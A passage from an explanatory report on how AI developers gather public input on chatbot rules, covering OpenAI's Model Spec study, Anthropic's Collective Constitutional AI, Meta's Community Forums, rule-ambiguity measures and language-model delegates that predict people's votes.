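Testing a proposal on the rankings that inspired it also exaggerates its benefits, for the same reason that the winning statement in Process 1 tends to be overrated. Holding back some prompts for a final test would reduce this problem, but OpenAI does not mention doing this in its account.

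The researcher's proposals depend on a different inference, from comments on particular replies to general rules. A participant who explains why they disliked one reply has not endorsed a general rule against such replies. OpenAI concedes that only going back to people would settle whether the explanations support the rule. It did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether those whose explanations led to a change would have approved it.

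### What OpenAI adopted and what it declined

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, considering safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the data could not show. It distinguished clarifications, where people wanted what the rules already intended, from changes of principle. It also said it would be less likely to change rules with a higher level of authority.

One adopted change clarified the rule on political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, the old wording allowed general persuasive content that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new wording allows content for a broad audience and explicitly covers any topic, politician, party or campaign. OpenAI's specification of October 2025 contains the new wording and lists a speech in favour of a candidate as an acceptable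 request.

Two other passages in the October edition fit what participants wanted. In one, the model should agree to write a paragraph criticising conversion therapy, which medical bodies regard as unscientific. In the other, a user who has lost their job and can't pay rent asks where to buy a rope, and the model should respond to the possible danger. The specification does not attribute either passage to the study, so the study's influence on them is plausible but unconfirmed.

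OwnYourAI lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to write more political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. This was in line with OpenAI's earlier statements, but the company postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards. The October edition still barred both, apart from erotica in settings such as art or science.

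Neither users nor developers can override the political rule. Even someone who asks the model to change their own vote should get only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they want to manipulate. OpenAI's guidance for political campaigns also prohibits individualised messages, even if a human reviews them first.

OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored persuasion seems sound. A single letter to a neighbour may look harmless, but millions of such letters could affect an election, and people cannot judge that effect from one case at a time. OpenAI notes that participants rated replies without weighing such effects. It could have described the effects and asked the same people again to see whether they still disagreed with the rule. Public input currently has the least influence on the rules that nobody can opt out of.

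### Measuring the ambiguity of a rule

Some disagreement arises because the text of a rule does not settle how it applies to a particular case. OpenAI gives the example of an instruction that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Readers could apply this instruction to the same four responses in different ways.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule's ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply it to concrete cases. Each rater says whether the rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A verdict of "permits" scores 1, "prohibits" scores 0, and "no" to both questions scores 0.5. A rater might answer "no" to both if, for example, a teacher bans AI for homework and a student uses it to quiz herself on the course material. If *x* is the average score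 for a case, the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), and the rule's ambiguity score is the average disagreement over all cases. If 15 of 30 raters say the rule permits a case and 15 say it prohibits it, the disagreement is 1. If 27 say it permits the case and 3 say it prohibits it, the disagreement is 0.36.

They tested the measure with 20 possible university speech rules and 20 real campus controversies. Thirty US adults judged each rule. Each person judged all 20 cases under two rules, which took a median of 18 minutes and paid $6. Testing all 20 rules therefore took 300 people and $1,800 in payments, which a developer could easily afford.

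Dong and colleagues also simulated the raters with a language model. The simulated scores put the rules in a similar order to the human scores, but the rank correlation was only 0.48. Asking a model to rate each rule's ambiguity directly worked much worse. For 20 rules that the researchers wrote to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings were in nearly the reverse of the intended order. Simulated raters may help a drafter find a bad sentence early, but the result comes from one subject and one country.

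Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements did not win wider support in four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They measured support by a statement's approval rate in whichever of the two opinion groups liked it less. Among the consensus statements written by the Habermas Machine, more ambiguous ones received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed.

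The ambiguity scores came from simulated raters, and the researchers did not check them against human ratings on these topics. If the pattern holds, a developer loses little support by writing specific rules. Vague wording would also be a less likely explanation for the high ratings in Fish and colleagues' pilots, though a clear rule can still be easy to agree with.

Dong and colleagues describe related work by He and colleagues, who measure the ambiguity of a rule for AI by how much a panel of language models disagrees about whether a reply complies with it. He and colleagues reduce the disagreement by repeatedly rewriting the rule or by telling the models how to interpret it, much as courts follow conventions for reading statutes.

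### Inferring principles from choices

Researchers have also tried to recover rules from people's choices automatically. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model is given pairs of chatbot replies, along with which reply a person preferred in each pair, and proposes principles that would explain the choices. A model then uses the principles to predict choices it wasn't given.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested this method with six language models on three collections of such choices. The predictions were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Different ways of proposing principles could produce lists that predicted choices equally well but differed considerably in content. Inferred principles are therefore hypotheses about why people chose as they did, and people still have to say whether they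 agree with the principles.

A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child, and the list contains "answer the question", "give complete information" and "leave medical decisions to professionals". The first two principles support stating a dose and the third supports a referral, so a majority vote would give the dose, while giving the medical principle priority would lead to a referral. If a language model receives the whole list, it makes this choice in a way we can't see.

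Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that received the whole list of principles with a majority vote of the principles, and the two gave the same answer only 73% of the time. A single model does not always apply a principle consistently, and different models agree even less often. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of replies, they agreed on which reply it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model.

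Better wording helped somewhat. Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles early and had the model rewrite mediocre ones using examples where they had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78%. Majority voting then predicted 64.6% of people's choices correctly, close to the language model's 65.5%. A developer might reasonably accept that small loss in accuracy for a method anybody can check.

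These findings apply to a slate as well as to inferred principles, because generative social choice returns a list with no order of priority. If each of five statements represents a fifth of the participants, the slate shows how much support each has but not which should prevail in a conflict. To resolve conflicts, OpenAI's specification gives every rule a level of authority, and if two rules at the highest level conflict, the model should by default do nothing. Participants asked to approve a set of rules should also see and rate the order of priority.

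### Testing an endorsed rule on cases

An organiser can find out where a rule goes wrong by comparing, on the same cases, what people think the rule implies, what they want the chatbot to do, and how the model applies the rule.

The cases should include a random sample of real requests, to show how often problems arise, and hard cases, to show where they arise. Dong and colleagues have a useful way of producing hard cases, in which a language model is given two rival versions of a rule and writes cases that comply with one and violate the other. The organiser should report results for the random and hard cases separately, since hard cases make disagreement look more common than it is. Participants could also contribute cases that worry them.

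A fresh group then judges the cases. Half of them see the rule and say whether it allows a particular reply. The other half do not see it and say whether the chatbot should give that reply, so that the rule's wording does not influence what they want. Meanwhile at least two different models apply the rule to the same cases, several times each. The combination of answers suggests what to change:

| What people think the rule implies | What people want | How the models apply it | What to change |
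|---|---|---|---|
| Most think it allows the reply | Most want the reply | They forbid it | Correct the model, or add this case to the rule as an example |
| Most think it allows the reply | Most reject the reply | They allow it | Change the rule |
| People are divided | Most want the reply | They differ | Reword the rule so that it clearly allows the reply |
| Most think it allows the reply | People are divided | They allow it | Offer a choice of settings, or put this question to a vote |

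Better drafting can fix every situation except the one in the last row. OpenAI's comparison of rankings counts all four situations as disagreement with the ranker, although each needs a different response.

If 100 people answer each of the two questions about each case, testing five rules with 20 cases each requires 20,000 judgments. At 40 judgments per person, as in Dong and colleagues' study, the organiser needs 500 people for about 20 minutes each. A result based on 100 people has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell a clear majority from an even split. The organiser should also run the models without the rule to check that the rule makes a difference.

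The organiser should hold back about a quarter of the cases from this round. After rewriting the rules, the organiser can show participants the new wording, the unused cases and the replies the new rules would produce, and ask them to rate the rules again. OpenAI's study did not include this step, which takes each participant only a few more minutes.

A model that can apply a rule when asked may still not follow it in conversation. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers and gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% for following OpenAI's specification, with lower scores for avoiding political manipulation. That model is now old, and OpenAI's own later tests show broad improvement in how well its models follow the specification. The organiser should still run the same cases through the finished chatbot and have people judge its replies.

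The test also needs repeating when the rules or the model change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision of the specification in August 2026, which clarified, among other things, how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This clarification is relevant to pseudoscience, one of the subjects on which participants had disagreed with the ranker a year earlier, so their rankings may no longer show whether people accept the current rule.

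## What AI developers have done with public input

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked members of the public how AI systems should behave, usually in groups of about 500 to 1,500 people. Almost all of this input came directly from people. Fish and colleagues' pilot on chatbot personalisation, which an OpenAI grant supported, is the only project known to have used a language model to predict how participants would rate statements they had not seen. The developers' own exercises collected votes, rankings and survey answers, and each company then decided how to use them.

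### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tries out ways for the public to shape AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues say they believe it was the first language model tuned on principles collected from the public.

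The training method, Constitutional AI, starts from a list of written principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model picks which of two replies to a prompt better fits a principle, and training then rewards replies like the ones it picked. Public input is fairly easy to use in this method because the principles are ordinary sentences.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the same experiment, reports that participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Earlier pilots without this screen had produced confused and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues thought the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans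 had heard of ChatGPT by then. But the screen required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample probably left out many people with little interest in AI whom a chatbot's rules would still affect.

Participants voted on Polis, where they had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Both accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the average per statement, and the average per person is 38.

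The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates and any statements it judged hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275, about a quarter of the original number. It rejected one statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so, a reason that would not apply to a current system that can send email. Even with only 275 statements, participants had voted on at most 14% of the possible participant-statement pairs. Polis filled in the missing votes with its usual averages when it sorted participants into two opinion groups, but nobody used a language model to predict them.

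### From votes to a constitution

The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated share of each opinion group that agrees. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they worried that a list of a very different length might disrupt training. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements were included.

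Each opinion group counts equally whatever its size, so a small group can keep out a statement it dislikes. But this protects only groups that the clustering finds. If 10% of the people in each group reject a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.81 and becomes a rule.

The result is a list of things that nearly everybody accepts rather than a proportional slate. If the 95 ideas were places on a slate, BJR would entitle any 11 participants with a shared view to one of them. That would be a strange way to choose rules that apply to every user, since the other 991 may oppose what those 11 want. But omitting every disputed idea leaves gaps. One statement put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of consensus, so the constitution gives no guidance on a conflict that the trained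 model will still have to handle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

Researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them by hand as instructions. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. Three people merged the statements independently and settled their differences by consensus. Anthropic was unsure whether merging was right, since keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better. No one weighted the principles by how much people cared about them.

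Huang and colleagues found roughly 50% overlap in ideas between the public constitution and Anthropic's. The public one put more weight on objectivity, clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. Part of the overlap may come from the 21 example statements that the organisers put on Polis to start the voting, because seven drew directly on Anthropic's constitution. But even if all seven ended up in the public constitution, they would explain only a small part of an overlap of nearly 50 ideas.

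### Comparing the two trained models

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another, the "Standard" model, on its own constitution. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small commercial model of the time, and were trained with the same data, settings and random seeds. Anthropic compared both with Claude Instant 1.2 to check that the training had worked.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
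|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, from human comparisons | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which are based on raters' preferences between models. A 22-point lead means raters preferred the leading model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant, whereas Anthropic reports no significant difference. The paper's table labels the row "harmfulness", but its text discusses harmlessness. If the text is right, the Standard model was very slightly safer.

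The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured this by asking questions that didn't give enough information to answer them and checking whether the model relied on stereotypes. The public model was less biased than the Standard model in all nine categories, including age, race and disability, and less biased than Claude Instant in six. The gap was especially large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. Huang and colleagues describe one trained model per constitution, so it is unclear how much of a small gap would remain if the models were trained again.

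Compared with the Standard model, the public model gave survey answers that were two to three points less similar to those of every US political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. It was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, for example, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

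None of these tests measures how faithfully a model follows its constitution. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it calls "likely a mistake" because some public principles may have had no relevant prompts. The comparison shows that a developer can train a model on rules from the public without a noticeable loss of ability, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the resulting chatbot behaves as the 1,002 people wanted. Neither account describes those people voting on the finished constitution or trying the model.

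At the time, Claude continued to run on the constitution that Anthropic's employees had compiled, and the public model remained a research model. The experiment later changed the product in one way. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic said it had added a principle about respect for disability rights that came from this research. When Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution in January 2026, it said it had sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, which is different from holding a public vote.

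### OpenAI's grants and pilots

In May 2023 OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 from the company's non-profit parent for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten, and in January 2024 OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported what those teams had learned.

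One team used a chatbot to present scenarios to people and turn their answers into "value cards" they could review. Another gave people voting tokens to spread over many statements, so they could show how strongly they felt. Fish and colleagues' team contributed generative social choice. OpenAI found AI tools useful in nearly all the projects, for tasks such as transcribing speech and combining answers.

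Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day, so a constitution based on a single vote may soon be out of date. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that these optimists also tended to approve more of how models behave. Speech recognition worked poorly in several Filipino languages, which made it harder to include their speakers.

The team called Collective Dialogues drafted guidelines, including one on vaccine information, with American participants. Every guideline won over 72% support among Democrats, among independents and among Republicans. In each session, a small group felt strongly that an AI assistant should never refuse certain questions, but a majority vote overrode them. On average, about 85% of participants supported a clause saying that the policy should be updated regularly.

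OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into its models, and said it would run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. The grants appear to have ended after one round. As of January 2025, the code repository OpenAI opened for them had last been updated in March 2024.

OpenAI continued the research with pilot studies, reported in February 2025, in which about 1,000 people each reviewed model behaviour and suggested rules. It said that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, but that early findings had directly informed some changes to its specification. It did not say which changes, so outsiders cannot judge how much influence the reviewers had.

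The August 2025 study was more open, since OpenAI published the data and explained which proposals it had adopted and which it had declined. Tyna Eloundou, one of the study's main contributors, had also co-written the report on the grants, but OpenAI does not mention any of the ten prototypes in its description of the study. Participants ranked replies on their own, without the discussion or voting tokens that grant teams had tried.

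In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment. It also said that any employee can comment on the specification or propose an edit, and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback regularly prompts changes, as do problems OpenAI finds internally, updates to its safety policies, and new products.

### Meta's Community Forums

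Meta has run the longest series of public consultations. It started in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation, then held a forum on bullying in virtual worlds that Meta says involved 6,488 people in 32 countries. Its first forum on generative AI, in October 2023, included 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The second, a year later, included 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

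Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs the forums with Meta, using a method called deliberative polling. A representative sample in each country answers a survey and reads briefing materials. Participants then talk in online groups of 8 to 10 with an automated moderator, put questions to a panel of experts, and answer the survey again. Comparing the two surveys shows how people's views change after they learn about the subject, which a vote on Polis does not show.

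Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, reports for Meta that opinions in 2023 moved by as much as 20.5% on some questions, often towards consensus. In the end, a majority accepted chatbots that seem human, provided people know they are talking to a chatbot. Majorities also thought that chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their replies if people know about it. Such conditions make a proposal easier to support, and what they require depends largely on what counts as informing someone.

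Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with guiding features that tell users about AI, informing the company's approach to chatbot memory, and helping a design team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. The page also describes "an overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it. Broxmeyer had made the weaker claim that a majority thought chatbots should be able to do so.

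That list of effects leaves out some of what participants wanted. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the forum with Meta and Stanford, reports that participants in Spain and Brazil strongly opposed romantic relationships between people and chatbots. Their views may have influenced Meta in ways it has not published. But a developer that chooses which findings to list can make a consultation look more influential than it was.

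In the 2024 forum, participants again supported giving AI agents memory, especially with transparency and user controls, and preferred agents adapted to their own culture over standardised ones. In response to criticism, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced that Meta would publish more about how it used the results, and that the lab would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what Meta had done with their input. In September 2025, Meta's account of the 2024 forum still listed findings but no product changes.

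The programme is still running. In November 2025, Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India (Meta, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*). A separate forum that month asked 550 people in the same two countries about privacy and wearable devices. Meta's index of forums, updated in June 2026, lists only one resulting product change, "mute assist", which uses speech detection in public virtual spaces. Meta says its forum on virtual worlds played a direct role in adding it.

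### What each exercise changed

The table covers the exercises that dealt with the behaviour of AI systems.

| Exercise | Who took part and what they did | What the language model did | Were unseen ratings predicted? | Did participants judge the outcome? | What the developer says it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults wrote and voted on statements | Learned from the resulting principles | No, though Polis filled gaps with averages to form groups | No vote on the final text or the model | One principle, on disability rights, in Claude 3's constitution |
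| OpenAI grants, 2023–24 | Ten teams, each with its own participants | Ran interviews, transcribed speech, drafted statements | Yes, in the generative social choice pilot | In that pilot, a fresh sample rated the slate | Set up a team for public input, but named no new rule |
| OpenAI pilots, reported February 2025 | About 1,000 people reviewed replies and proposed rules | Not stated | Not stated | They saw proposals, but perhaps not the final rules | Some changes to the specification, not named |
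| OpenAI study, August 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked replies | Ranked the same replies by the specification and proposed edits | No, the ranker applied the rules | No | Clarified the rule on political content, declined one proposal and postponed another |
| Meta forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries discussed and answered surveys | No language model named, but software moderated the groups | No | Follow-up calls announced later | User notifications, approach to memory, more neutral default |
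| Meta forum, 2024 | 887 people in five countries did the same | As in 2023 | No | Follow-up calls announced | None named by September 2025 |
| Industry forum, 2025 | 503 people in two countries did the same | As in 2023 | No | Not stated | None named in Meta's June 2026 index |

The last column is the weakest part of the evidence because it relies on the companies' own accounts. Meta might have added user notifications without a forum, since regulators and critics were asking for similar things. OpenAI's change to its rule on political content is easier to trace to public input, because OpenAI published the rankings and the new rule can be compared with an older version. Anthropic provided the best evidence that public input can alter a model by training two models that differed only in their constitutions, but it sold neither of them.

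### Steps towards shared control

People who see these exercises as steps towards shared control believe that those affected by a technology should have a say in it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that public input is crucial if generative AI is going to shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. Collective Constitutional AI provides some evidence that such input is practical. A thousand people wrote usable rules and largely agreed on them, and the model lost almost no ability as a result. A developer who claims that public rules would ruin its product now has to explain why this case is an exception.

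Developers have also made some progress over time. OpenAI first paid outsiders to build prototypes, then made changes after its pilots without naming them, and later ran a study in which it published the data and explained why it declined to make some changes. Meta added follow-up calls and brought in competitors. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies, a trade publication, that the company's commitment to democratic input was "very real". That is only a statement of intent, but Meta has kept holding forums, which cost money.

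Supporters can also argue that these early results should not bind anyone. The 1,002 Americans had no mandate from the rest of the world, and Huang and colleagues are careful not to claim that this group represents the will of the US public. Researchers also made many judgment calls in turning the votes into principles. OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political persuasion, although many of its participants wanted it. On this view, companies should learn how to consult people well before they promise to obey the result.

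### Consultations the company may ignore

The case for scepticism is that in every exercise in the table, the developer chose the topic or the funding and could reject the results. None of the published accounts describes a prior commitment to adopt a result. Bachmann and colleagues cite a framework that ranks participation from minimal consultation to substantive collective control, and every exercise in the table seems to belong near the lower end. Bachmann and colleagues also argue that the public should decide how much weight each group's preferences get, so that companies cannot use technical arguments to override public input. No developer in the table has given the public that decision.

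In its August 2025 study, OpenAI changed its Model Spec where participants wanted what the company already intended, and declined or postponed changes that went against its intentions. About half of the ideas in the American public's constitution were not in Anthropic's, and only the principle on disability rights is known to have been added to Claude's constitution.

Participants could say how a chatbot should behave but not whether a company should build or release it. Huang and colleagues warn that their work could do harm by distracting people from public input into governance and organisational decisions. The public also needs the developer's help to put its rules into practice. Anthropic doubted that the team could have trained its models without the engineers who invented the method, so a public body that disliked how a company applied the body's constitution could not easily train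 a rival model.

The second reading describes the present arrangements better, because nothing obliges a company to act on the results. The first may still turn out to be right about where these arrangements lead. The case of disability rights shows that the public can raise something a developer's staff had not emphasised, and that the developer may adopt it. But there is no case in which public input led a company to adopt a rule it had opposed. Such a case would be better evidence of shared control than additional forums would be.

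An organiser who wants more than a consultation can ask the developer, before recruiting participants, to state which rules are open to change, how much support a proposal needs, and by what date it will either adopt each successful proposal or publish its reasons for refusing. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, Anthropic could have promised to do this for every statement with a group-aware consensus above 0.9. The highest score was 0.96, so at least one statement would have qualified, and participants could have checked whether Anthropic kept its promise.

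## Standing delegates that vote for absent citizens

Public consultations on AI rules end, but new questions about AI behaviour keep arising. Once models could send email, for example, it began to matter whether they should report illegal activity. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023) expected the value questions facing AI systems to become much harder. His examples range from whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke to which drugs are safe enough to approve.

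One answer is to keep a model of each participant, called a delegate, and consult it whenever a new question comes up. Delegates apply virtual democracy, which predicts people's votes from models of their preferences, to questions that nobody had written when those people took part. Gudiño-Rosero traces the idea to Hidalgo, who in 2018 proposed augmented democracy, in which software agents would let citizens take a position on each policy separately instead of choosing a candidate and accepting the whole programme.

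### What a delegate is built from and what it does

The simplest delegate is a prompt that describes a group. One forum post, *democratic ai constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, has a language model represent conservatives, liberals or environmentalists in a debate about an AI constitution. None of these characters is based on a particular person, so nobody can confirm whether the model got their opinion right.

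A delegate for a real person can draw on that person's demographic details, past choices or writing. Kraiczy and colleagues used all three to simulate people who had discussed the 2024 US campus protests on Remesh. Each simulation's prompt contained the participant's demographic profile, written opinions and votes on other people's opinions.

The organiser also has to decide whether the delegate votes, rates or argues. A vote is easy to count and to check against the person's own answer, but it doesn't show how strongly the person feels. Ratings do, and Process 1 needs them to build a slate. Language models asked for a number tend to choose the middle of the scale, so Gudiño-Rosero had his agents write one sentence about how far they agreed with a text. Software then compared that sentence with five reference sentences, ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and calculated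 a rating between 1 and 5. A delegate that argues can also give reasons, but the person may never have considered them.

A delegate should be able to abstain, for example when its answer depends on how the options are presented. Without tuning, the models in Gudiño-Rosero's Brazilian study always picked whichever proposal came first. Even after tuning, in some cases they gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when he swapped the order. An organiser can ask every question in both orders and record an abstention when the answers differ.

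Abstentions can distort a result. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people are easy to predict and 60% of them favour a rule, while the other 400 are hard to predict and only 30% of them favour it. In total, 480 people are in favour and 520 against. If the delegates of the hard-to-predict people all abstain, the rule appears to have 60% support. When a delegate abstains, the person should therefore be asked directly. Asking 100 of the 400 at random would reveal that their views differ from those of the other 600, but settling a vote this close would require answers from nearly all 400.

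### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

The Brazilian study first appeared in 2024 and forms the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis. Its 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. He tuned each model on the choices of half the volunteers and had it predict the choices of the other half from their demographic details. LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model, was right 76.7% of the time, and three other models were right 69 to 70% of the time. An older language model, BERT, did no better than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

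The models beat the "bundle rule", the assumption that people always side with their own camp's candidate, in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers had chosen a proposal by Lula, the left-wing candidate, the bundle rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time.

Party programmes seldom include rules for chatbots, so choices between two proposals from the same candidate are a better guide to how well delegates would predict votes on AI rules. The bundle rule makes no prediction for these same-candidate pairs, and the models were right 65 to 77% of the time.

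The models also helped to estimate what the whole group wanted. Gudiño-Rosero scored each proposal by how often people chose it when it appeared in a pair. Scores based on a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points. Delegates therefore seem most useful when very few people have answered.

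### From individual accuracy to a majority

Whether 75% accuracy per person is good enough to find the majority depends on which way the errors go. Suppose first that each delegate has a 25% chance of being wrong, whatever its person thinks and whatever the other delegates do. If a share *s* of people support a rule, the expected share of delegates voting for it is

0.75*s* + 0.25(1 − *s*) = 0.25 + 0.5*s*

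On average, the delegates favor the same side as the public, but by half the margin. When real support is 52%, support among the delegates averages 51%. With 1,000 delegates, the result typically varies by about 1.4 points around that average, so they pick the majority's side only about three times in four. With 10,000 delegates, they pick it about 99% of the time.

Even in this best case, 1,000 delegates of this quality identify the majority in a close vote only about as reliably as 250 randomly chosen members of the same group who answer for themselves.

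Now suppose 600 of 1,000 people support the rule and the delegates are still right about 750 of the 1,000, but most of their errors favor the same side.

| Supporters counted as opponents | Opponents counted as supporters | Support according to the delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 55% |
| 175 | 75 | 50% |
| 200 | 50 | 45% |
| 250 | 0 | 35% |

The first row is the average result when errors are independent. Once more than 70% of the errors count against the rule, the delegates reject a rule that has a clear majority. If real support is 52%, they reject it once just over 54% of the errors count against it. Adding delegates does not help, because it reduces the random variation but not the lean in the errors, so the wrong answer looks more certain.

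Errors that lean one way are a particular risk for delegates because they usually run on the same language model. If the model misinterprets a new question or strongly favours one answer by default, this can skew all their votes in the same direction. The organiser therefore needs to know how many errors went in each direction on similar questions, as well as the accuracy figure for individuals.

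### Agents that stand for lawmakers

In the second chapter of his thesis, Gudiño-Rosero built agents for people with a long public record. He used votes, speeches and party documents from 2003 to 2023 for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. A language model turned each lawmaker's record into a graph linking documents, policies, votes and the groups affected. An agent could then look up what the lawmaker had done on a subject.

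Each of these agents had to start from its lawmaker's actual vote on a proposal and supplied only the reasons, not a vote of its own. A mediating model then wrote four short drafts of a common statement for the party. The agents explained what each draft got right, left out or distorted, and the mediator revised the best-rated draft. This continued for five rounds.

Gudiño-Rosero tested the method on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between January 2024 and February 2026. He sorted each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counted a faction as covered by a statement if its agents rated the statement at least 3.75 out of 5 on average. The generated statements covered significantly more factions than the party's press release in 47 of 62 comparisons, including 9 of 10 for The Centre and 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party.

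The comparison favours the generated statements, because the agents that scored them had spent five rounds telling the mediator what to change. Press releases also have other purposes, such as showing a united party. No lawmaker rated any of the texts. Gudiño-Rosero checked the agents' ratings of press releases against ratings that a model produced from the same lawmakers' speeches about the proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for The Centre and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. The strong result for The Centre therefore comes from agents that may not represent its lawmakers well.

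### Consulting simulated people before answering

Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, propose consulting simulated people without holding a vote. Their method, simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), is meant for users who ask a chatbot what they ought to do or think. Such questions have no agreed right answer, so Milli and colleagues see the main danger as a model steering users towards its own conclusion. Under SAGE, the model instead chooses a population that suits the question, though the user may be able to change this choice. It asks simulated members for their opinions, combines these into a reply, and shows the user whom it consulted and how representative the reply is.

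Consulting a thousand simulated people for every message would be slow and expensive. Kraiczy and colleagues therefore keep a large pool and consult only a few members, perhaps ten. A small, fast model predicts where each person's answer would fall in a space that places similar views close together. A routing algorithm, the spatial expanding approval rule, then picks whom to consult.

Each simulated person starts with a budget of 1, and each of the *k* places among the people consulted requires *n/k*, where *n* is the size of the pool. Circles grow at the same speed around all the predicted answers. When the people inside a circle have *n/k* left between them, the person at its centre gets a place and *n/k* is deducted from the group's combined budget. The circles keep growing until every place is filled.

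Suppose the pool has six people and there are three places, so each place represents two people. Four people hold the same view, and the other two each hold a different one. The four get two places immediately, which is their full share, and the other two must share the last place. Two thirds of the pool therefore get two thirds of the places. Ordinary k-means clustering would pick one person for each of the three views, leaving the four with a single place.

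If the positions are exact and the simulations faithful, the chosen answers meet the standard of representation that Kraiczy and colleagues use, in which larger groups are entitled to more places. The pool can itself be a random sample of a much larger population. For one question, they prove that the following number of simulations is enough:

*n* = ln(2*kN*/δ) / (2ε²)

Here *N* is the size of the population, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and ε is how much larger a group must be before the guarantee covers it. With ten places, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, a population of 100,000 requires about 9,700 simulations and one of 8 billion requires about 16,000. Kraiczy and colleagues give roughly 9,000 for 8 billion, but their formula gives that figure for ε = 0.04.

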